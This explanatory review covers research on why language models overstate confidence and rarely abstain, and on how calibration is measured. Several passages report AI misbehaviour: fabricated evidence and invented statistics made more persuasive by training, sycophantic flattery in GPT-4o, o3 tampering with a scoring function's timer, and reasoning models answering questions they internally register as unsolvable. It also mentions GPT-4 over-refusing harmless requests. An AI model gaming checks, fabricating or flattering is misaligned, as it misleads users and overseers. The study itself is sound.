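The models hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing after training. In the reading task, they also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence.

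This happened because training made the reading model's arguments more consistent and its made-up evidence, including invented statistics, more believable. The original model often fabricated evidence too, but that evidence could be irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Training also made the programs harder to read, and many incorrect ones passed every test that evaluators wrote for them.

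Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models on true correctness. These models did become more correct, and their errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from rewarding approval where it differs from correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

This is strong evidence that preference training can make unjustified claims more believable, but we can learn little from it about hedging. The reading model had to pick an answer and argue for it, so it couldn't express uncertainty after reading the passage. The evaluators judged only whether the output was correct, and couldn't reward a candid answer over a slick one.

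### Confidence or good news?

Raters may also like an answer because it agrees with them or tells them what they hoped to hear. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. It can look like overconfidence, but the two sometimes have opposite effects. If a user challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?", a sycophantic model backs down, while a merely overconfident one keeps its answer.

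In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the largest drop in how often models admitted ignorance, in a setting where both tendencies could be at work. An AI shopping assistant advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the price. The researchers varied the assistant's information about the cheapest product. In a third of 3,600 scenarios, the information showed that the product had the feature, in a third it showed that the product lacked it, and in a third it was missing. They compared Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were as follows.

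| The assistant's information | Claims the feature is present, before and after | Says it is uncertain, before and after | Claims the feature is absent, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Information missing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the information was missing, the assistant became much less likely to admit it. But unfounded denials fell by about two thirds, whereas a simple preference for confidence should have increased them along with unfounded promises. The assistant learned to say yes, even in most cases where it had information showing the opposite and so had no need to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pleasing customers than about confidence as such.

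Liang and colleagues also asked whether the training had confused the model about the facts. Their "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth, is

BI = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|,

where the belief is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked a multiple-choice question about it, and the claim is whether the assistant asserts or denies the statement to the customer. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had much the same information but had become less committed to reporting it.

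Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but only by about 9.4% on a broader set of 2,400 requests for advice. Training on customers' satisfaction before they discover what they have bought is also close to a worst case, because at that point an honest "I don't know" can only disappoint them.

The same tendency to agree appeared in GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after users complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company attributed the behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This shows that rewarding approval can noticeably change a widely used chatbot, but here it mainly changed how readily the chatbot agreed with people.

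The tests of reward models provide the cleanest evidence for a bias about confidence alone. Questions about capitals don't indicate what the user hopes to hear, and two versions of an answer that differ only in expressed confidence agree with the user equally, yet the reward models scored them differently.

### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested GPT-4 on the same set of multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. For each version, OpenAI grouped the answer options (A to D) by the probability the model gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the probability equals the share of correct options. The pretrained model came close to this, and the post-trained model was significantly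 worse.

Training on rewards can distort the probabilities in these graphs even if nobody cares about tone, so the graphs don't prove that raters taught GPT-4 to be overconfident. As with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score, a model that earns a point for choosing the right letter does best by putting all its probability on the more likely option. If the evidence makes A right 70% of the time, the model's probability for A will still approach 100%.

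A later study fits this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on example answers and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation. The first two, trained with log loss, were better calibrated, while the third was significantly miscalibrated. This better-controlled comparison confirms the finding but doesn't extend it to newer models, because Mistral-7B dates from 2023.

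Multiple-choice calibration is also a narrow test of how a chatbot behaves. The model chooses from a list of answers, so it can't invent one, and the list usually doesn't include "I don't know". The test also measures only the model's internal confidence, which often differs from the confidence it expresses. And a paragraph of advice may contain a dozen claims, each with its own chance of being wrong. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on medical exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. Answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time. But the researchers could check calibration only on multiple-choice questions, and they described measuring it in long answers as an open problem.

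### When preference training helps

The same report on GPT-4 contains evidence in favour of preference training. The pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but it improved greatly after training on human feedback. For instance, the trained model rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI didn't check whether the training data contained questions from the test, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

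Raters can catch a popular misconception by recognising it or looking it up, but a made-up birthday for a private person is much harder to catch. So training on human ratings could plausibly reduce misconceptions while encouraging made-up details.

Human feedback can also make a model too cautious. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model sometimes refused harmless requests or hedged excessively, and vague instructions to raters could cause such behaviour. OpenAI responded by adding copies of GPT-4 as graders, which used a written rubric to classify a response as, for example, a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or a safe answer. The classification affected the reward. The rubrics concerned dangerous requests, but a developer could use the same method to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know something.

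OpenAI's guidelines rank abstentions below right answers and above wrong ones. Suppose raters follow this ranking in 90% of comparisons. A right answer then beats "I don't know" 90% of the time, so its reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher. If raters spot every error, the ranking also penalizes a wrong answer, which gets 2.2 points less than "I don't know", and a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

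If raters take some wrong answers for right ones, they will prefer those to "I don't know" as well, and the penalty shrinks.

| Wrong answers that raters take for right | How often a wrong answer beats "I don't know" | Reward for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" at 0 | Answering pays if the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −2.20 | more than 50% sure |
| 25% | 30% | −0.85 | more than 28% sure |
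| 50% | 50% | 0 | at all likely to be right |
| 70% | 66% | +0.66 | giving any answer, even a wrong one |

When raters accept 50% of wrong answers, the reward works like binary grading. Above that, a wrong answer earns more than an abstention, even if every rater tries to follow the guidelines. In Wen and colleagues' reading task with the general reward model, preference training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from just below 50% to well above it. Good instructions might therefore protect against bluffing at first but fail as the model's arguments improve, unless the raters improve too.

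More time and better tools help raters. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, and the answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model was also trained on untimed judgements, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing. Their programming evaluators could run the code and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), but made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues point to research on giving raters AI-written critiques and test cases, although most of those studies did not test the methods on subtle, misleading errors.

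The training experiments by Leng, Wen and Liang all used models with seven or eight billion parameters, first released in 2023 or 2024. They show how preference training can reward unjustified confidence, but not how strongly it does so in the chatbots of 2026, whose developers combine it with other rewards. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, write that preference training can treat abstention as unhelpful, and found that 11 frontier models rarely abstained even when told the penalty for errors. But Gemini 4 Argon has a very low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so human feedback evidently doesn't inevitably make a model bluff. Neither result separates the effect of human feedback from that of the models' other training.

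## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers discourage "I don't know"?

A program that compares a model's final answer with a key gives no extra credit for a persuasive tone, so training on such checks avoids the main weakness of human raters. But the usual check, like most benchmarks, gives 1 for a match and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", and in training these scores change the model directly.

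### One question, eight answers

In group relative policy optimisation, the method described earlier, training makes each answer in a group more or less likely according to its advantage, which An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, give as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards.

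Suppose a model answers a question eight times. One answer is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −0.38 | −2.27 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Training favours attempting an answer over abstaining, because the seven attempts gain a total of 0.38 and the abstention loses 0.38. It doesn't favour the wrong answers themselves, since each loses exactly as much as the abstention.

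If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero, so nothing discourages the false claims.

How strongly training discourages abstention depends on how hard the question is. If seven answers are right and one is an abstention, the abstention's advantage is −2.65, seven times as negative as before. That is reasonable, because the model evidently could have answered. On hard questions, training discourages each abstention only weakly, but it boosts the rare right answer the most, and a right answer that turns up once in eight attempts is more likely to be a lucky guess.

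### When the grader accepts wrong answers

The arithmetic so far assumes that every answer is graded correctly. That is realistic for sums, but a factual answer can have many correct wordings, so developers often use a language model or a loose text match to grade it. An and Xu, for example, test their models with "bidirectional string matching". If a match means that either text contains the other, "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet" would be marked correct when the reference answer is "Carl Ginet".

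Suppose an attempt has probability p of being right, and the grader accepts a share e of wrong answers. The attempt then earns p + (1 − p)e on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a model with no chance of being right therefore earns e on average by answering.

This matters most for questions where a perfect grader would score every response zero, so that none would gain an advantage. Take a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, independently of each other, there is a 30% chance that it accepts at least one of the seven. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the abstention gets −0.38. Wrongly rejecting some right answers doesn't cancel this out, because a rejected answer scores zero, the same as an abstention.

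Real graders' mistakes probably aren't independent. Some graders tend to accept long answers, and training with such a grader will reinforce length, along with whatever else the accepted answers have in common.

Programs that check code can fail too. In its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes a test in which METR, a research nonprofit, asked o3 to make a calculation run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, the model successfully tampered with the scoring function, for instance by patching the timer to record an implausibly short time. This happened in an evaluation, not in training, but it shows that a capable model can pass an automatic check without doing the work.

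### Training on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this kind of training affects refusals. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They used an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, but the reward gave the same incentive.

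They then tested the models on questions with no answer. These included 600 word problems with faults such as missing information, and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% after.

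Next, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares refusals after the two kinds of training.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined: standard training → 10% mix | Unanswerable factual questions declined: standard training → 10% mix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
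| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse with a modest loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 88% and its Instruct version from 90% to 85%. The smallest model needed a 30% mix before it refused reliably. Whether reinforcement learning reduces refusals therefore depends on whether "I don't know" ever earns a reward.

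But the mix doesn't reward admitting ignorance in general. If a model estimates that a problem has probability u of being unanswerable and that it has probability p of solving it, it does best to decline when u is greater than p. When u is zero, declining earns no reward, however hard the problem is. The models were learning to spot faulty questions, which is a different skill from recognizing that they lack a fact, such as someone's birthday.

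The factual results may also look better than they are, because every factual question in the test was unanswerable and all the answerable tests were in mathematics. A model that had learned to decline almost any factual question would score just as well. The measure of refusal is also narrow, since it counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the place for the final answer. A model that instead explained which number was missing would count as failing to refuse, so some of the original drop in refusals could be a change in format.

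Mohamadi and colleagues tested the reward more cleanly, on problems that do have answers. As a baseline for their experiments with error penalties, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", but only a correct solution earned a point. The trained model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A larger baseline model, trained on competition mathematics, abstained just as rarely and got 11.4% wrong. Both models learned to abstain when wrong answers lost points, so they were capable of it. The baselines show that a 1/0 reward doesn't teach abstention, but they don't show how much abstention it removes.

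### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning mainly to make reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The best-known evidence that such models abstain less comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a set of over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows.

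The 24% average drop mentioned earlier comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Both learned to reason by imitating reasoning that other models had written, not through reinforcement learning. They may have copied a habit that reinforcement learning gave those other models, but the comparison can't show where the habit came from.

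More direct but less discussed evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, for most kinds of question, abstention improved during fine-tuning on example answers and during preference training, then got worse after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. They found consistent results in a 70-billion-parameter model. For questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop in abstention came earlier, during fine-tuning on example answers.

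These results depend on a small language model that judged whether each response was an abstention. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from two ordinary models. If the judge is equally unreliable for both models in a pair, its errors should shrink the difference between them, not create one. But reasoning models may phrase their caveats differently, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

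The models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to state this in their output. We'd expect this if training rewards only the final answer, because a model then loses the point for doubt in its answer but not for doubt in its working.

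A more recent test seems to show a similar effect. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", so any information a model gives about them is made up. In many cases, reasoning models answered instead of abstaining more often than smaller general-purpose models did. However, the reasoning models dated from 2025, and the general-purpose models differed widely from one another. Gemma 3 gave an answer 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%, so whether a model reasons is far from the main factor in whether it answers.

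### False claims on the way to a right answer

A reward for the final answer also reinforces everything the model wrote before it. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, where trying and abandoning wrong approaches is part of solving the problem. On a factual question, the abandoned attempts are false statements about the world, and the reward reinforces those too.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether training makes models retain those statements. They trained six open models with group relative policy optimisation on general trivia questions and on questions about stories they had taught the models beforehand. They then took false claims from the reasoning behind correct answers and checked whether the models later chose those claims in multiple-choice questions where the other three options were also plausible but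 made up.

The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose a false claim that had led up to a rewarded answer. For false claims about questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the claim in its working made almost no difference. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, which fits the worked example, because a right answer has a larger advantage when right answers are rarer.

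Atmakuru and Goyal then added "none of the above" as the correct option. After training, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average for claims in the training set, with no consistent change for other claims. This test is the closest the study comes to measuring abstention, although rejecting three options isn't the same as admitting ignorance. In this experiment, the models seem to have become more confident in particular falsehoods without becoming less willing to say "none of the above" in general.

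Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a multiple-choice test also can't show how often the models would produce these falsehoods unprompted. They did find that the claims became more probable as free text after the relevant update. Accuracy on new questions also improved, by 3.22% for trivia and 8.93% for the stories, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would consider the training successful.

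### o3 and o4-mini

The most prominent example in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and reported that they hallucinated more than its earlier reasoning model, o1. OpenAI tested the models on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. OpenAI doesn't state exactly what the hallucination rate is a share of, but it is probably all questions, because accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA add up to almost 100% for both new models. If so, the final column below gives the share of questions that each model didn't answer.

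| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions in every hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Its accuracy was therefore 12 points higher, but its net score would be 5 points lower if each error deducted a point. OpenAI says o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate.

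A 1/0 reward would be expected to produce this result, but OpenAI said it didn't know the cause and that more research was needed. All three models went through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't include a model trained without it. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models store less knowledge, and o4-mini's low accuracy supports that explanation. Outsiders can't examine PersonQA. The AI blogger Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details of the test and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

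### Reasoning models that hallucinate less

OpenAI's reported results for o3's successor suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always produce more bluffing. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and claims "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" for the GPT-5 family. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* relays OpenAI's figures for the hallucination rate in typical chats, which was 4.8% for GPT-5 when it reasoned and 22% for o3.

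On SimpleQA the gain was much smaller for the large model than for the small one. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists these results without web access:

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% |
| gpt-5-main (answers without long reasoning) | 46% | 47% |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 was wrong less often than the version without long reasoning, mainly because it got more answers right. It still attempted about 95% of the questions. The small version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini on SimpleQA because it declined half the questions. So a model can reason at length and still abstain often. OpenAI hasn't shown which change in training made the difference.

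Reviews of the research report similar disagreement. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts findings from two groups. Yao and colleagues found that models hallucinated less after fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, but more after either stage alone. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) also reports that Chen and colleagues found substantially more hallucination from reasoning models in long factual answers.

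Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else matched, made a model better at reasoning but worse on facts, and found none. Most comparisons changed the data, the rewards and the training method together. Shi and colleagues did start from fixed models, but they measured how often models refused unanswerable questions, not how often ordinary factual answers were wrong. Yu and colleagues add that the lack of such a comparison leaves the question open and doesn't prove there is no harm.

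Some of the disagreement may come from using "more reasoning" to mean both training a model with more reinforcement learning and letting a finished model think for longer. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 think for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of faulty mathematics problems and less often on another. With o1, more reasoning effort had mixed effects. On factual questions, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that thinking for longer can help a model recall what it knows.

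*HalluWorld* (2026), which checks claims against an artificial world where the truth is known, found that extra reasoning made little overall difference to how often two 2026 models hallucinated. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both with reasoning off and at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting. That increase was concentrated in questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Only the reasoning setting varied, not the training, so we can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning had made either model more or less inclined to guess.

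Longer reasoning helps most when it leads the model to look something up. Without web access, tests like SimpleQA measure how a model responds from memory alone, but o3 and its successors can search the web in ordinary use. A model that finds a birthday by searching doesn't need to choose between guessing and declining to answer.

### Does the habit spread from mathematics to facts?

Developers reward mathematics and code so heavily because programs can easily check the answers, but most complaints about hallucination concern facts. The incentive argument therefore holds only if the habit of always answering carries over from mathematics and code to factual questions.

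Shi and colleagues have the best evidence that this kind of training can discourage "I don't know". Training only on mathematics reduced refusals of factual questions that nobody could answer, and refusals rose again when unanswerable mathematics problems were added to the training. The experiment didn't test whether mathematics training also leads a model to make up an obscure date when it doesn't know the real one.

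Yin and colleagues found that training on GSM8K made models call tools they didn't have, which also suggests that the habit spreads. But Ravikumar points out that the same problem appeared when the researchers used a prompt to switch a model into reasoning mode, without further training. So at least part of the effect comes from reasoning itself rather than from rewarding right answers.

### What the laboratories reward

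OpenAI says it trained o3 with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", but doesn't give the reward for a wrong answer or an abstention. The reward could have been 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It could also have included a penalty for errors that was too small to discourage guessing, or a separate score from a reward model that scored hedged answers lower. Each of these could produce a model that makes more claims, and the published test scores are consistent with all three.

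The 1/0 reward is also used outside experiments. Atmakuru and Goyal cite several developers of open models, including DeepSeek and the makers of Olmo, who use questions that call for knowledge in reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome. The worked example may be close to how those models are trained. For closed models, the experiments show what a given reward would do, but not whether a company uses it. Outsiders could find out much more if companies released copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, together with the reward. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy from each stage of training, which let Kirichenko and colleagues trace a drop in abstention to reinforcement learning.

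## Do models know when they are guessing, and how can an outsider tell?

A penalty for errors can make a model decline to guess but still answer what it knows only if the model can tell the two apart. Suppose a model gets 64 of 100 questions right but assigns every answer the same 64% chance of being right. If the penalty is below about 1.8 points, the model scores best by answering everything, and all 36 errors remain. If the penalty is higher, it scores best by declining everything, including the 64 questions it would have got right.

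A model is bluffing if it states an answer as fact despite having low internal confidence in it, and better incentives might stop this behavior. If its internal confidence is as high for its errors as for what it knows, it is simply mistaken. A flat statement such as "3 July" looks the same in both cases, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### How to score a confidence rating

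Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success, is a common measure, but a model can do perfectly on it by giving every claim the same rating. The Brier score looks at each claim separately. It is the average of

(c − o)²,

where c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. A third measure, called AUROC, depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the chance that a right claim has a higher rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

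The table applies all three to the earlier example of ten claims, of which seven are right, and adds a fourth way of rating them.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 60% on five claims, 80% on the other five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 95% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the seven right claims, 85% on the three wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

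The last model has the worst calibration error, but its confidence ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who treated every answer rated below 90% as "I don't know" would avoid every error. AUROC measures only this separation, so the model gets a perfect score even though 85% is far too high for claims that are all wrong.

The Brier score reflects both problems, which is why it can serve as a training reward. But a model that gets 2 of 100 questions right and rates every answer at 0% has an excellent Brier score of 0.02, even though its ratings don't separate the two right answers from the rest. All three measures also compare confidence with an answer key, so they count a lucky guess stated at 95% as well-placed confidence.

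### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found much better calibration in Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

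In one experiment, researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to choose "True" or "False". They took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this figure was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest models rated above 50% were right far more often than their answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it rated one of them also helped, though less for long answers.

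In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its success before answering. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the network, to predict that share from the question alone. The table gives results for two versions of the largest model, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks.

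| Task | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier | Four-task training: AUROC | Four-task training: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

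On new trivia questions, the model mostly predicted correctly which ones it would get right. This ability carried over unevenly to other tasks. After trivia training, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its overall confidence level was wrong, so its Brier score was still more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic itself. On story passages, its predictions were worse than predicting 50% every time.

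The predictor may have learned which questions are hard for anyone rather than what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predictor was slightly better at forecasting its own model's success than the other's. A sense of general difficulty would still be useful for deciding when to abstain. More encouragingly, predicted success rose when the researchers put a relevant source document in the prompt, so the prediction responds to at least some kinds of grounds for an answer.

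The success rate can be misleading. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three-quarters of the time and so appear to know the answer fairly well. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also includes a brief test of models trained on human preferences. These seemed badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, as GPT-4 did after post-training, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. This setting flattens all the model's probabilities by the same rule, so that 99% on one of two options becomes about 86%. If that is enough to correct the overconfidence, the training exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful. The model still has the information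 it needs to abstain, though a user who sees only its answers can't tell that it does.

### A default of declining to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, affect one another and the model's output. They found that a circuit for declining to answer is active by default. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress the circuit and the model answers.

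Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie* illustrates this with two names. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The basketball player Michael Jordan's name activates the features for a known entity, which override the default.

According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, these mechanisms determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. They can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. A scientist's name may appear thousands of times in the training data without her birthday ever appearing. If the name alone is enough to switch off the default of saying it doesn't know, the model will produce a date. The Anthropic researchers suggest that many hallucinations begin this way.

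This is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument that a language model has no useful signal for when to abstain, because Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently has one. That signal tracks familiarity, though, so it will fail for little-known facts about well-known people. Some invented answers therefore aren't bluffs in any strong sense, because recognising the name removed the doubt that the model would otherwise be hiding. Further training might make the suppression more selective, but a warning in the prompt may do little if the mistake happens earlier. According to the earlier finding, reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it, which looks much more like bluffing.

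### What models say about their own confidence in 2026

The fact-checking company Lenz had five frontier models judge 997 claims and rate their confidence. The models were not unanimous on 63% of the claims. They reported high confidence in the great majority of their verdicts, and they disagreed no less often when their confidence was high.

When models give incompatible verdicts, at least one of them must be wrong, so high ratings from all of them can't all be justified. But the amount of disagreement depends partly on which verdicts the models can choose from. Simon Willison, posting as simonw (2026) on the forum Hacker News, criticised an earlier version of Lenz's study because a claim can be both misleading and true, and because models had no way to say they couldn't verify a claim. The models split between true and false on the claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow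 on 18 May 2026, which a model without a search tool can't check. The first version shows how a test can force models to guess, though Lenz later revised its method and still found substantial disagreement.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling, which exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday, needs neither an answer key nor the model's cooperation.

Semantic entropy, which comes from work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of samples with each meaning, the entropy is

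H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Ten differently worded answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0. If eight of ten answers date a bridge to 1932 and two to 1933, the entropy is 0.50. Three different birthdays in three attempts give an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three samples.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses this kind of agreement to decide when a model should decline to answer. The model produces several answers and rates how similar they are, which gives a confidence score g(x) for question x. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the rule as abstaining when g(x) is below a threshold λ. The developer picks λ using questions with known answers to keep the error rate below a chosen limit α.

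The method kept errors within the limit on several sets of questions. On a set with long responses, it abstained significantly less than a rule using the probability of the exact wording, while on short trivia answers the two did about equally well. This makes sense because a long answer can be worded in many more ways. However, the guarantee covers only the average over questions like those used to set the threshold, and a model could meet the limit by declining all questions.

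A model can give the same answer every time without knowing whether it is right. One that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, with an entropy of 0. Later training can make a guess just as stable. Kadavath and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's predictions to whatever earned the most reward, so a model that once spread its guesses over many dates might end up always saying 3 July. It would then pass the test without learning anything about the birthday.

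A model's answers can also vary when it isn't guessing. When asked for a composite number, a model that can correctly define the term may still name a different one each time. Checking for variation therefore works best on questions with one right answer.

### Firm wording and unstable answers

Comparing how certain an answer sounds with how often the model gives it when asked repeatedly shows how far the model overstates its confidence. For example, a reader might take a flat "3 July" as close to 100% certain. If only one answer in three gives that date, the gap between expressed and internal confidence is about two-thirds. "I'd only be guessing, but perhaps 3 July" would leave a much smaller gap. The measure needs someone to judge how certain the words sound, and readers disagree about that. It also shows no gap when the model firmly repeats the same error every time.

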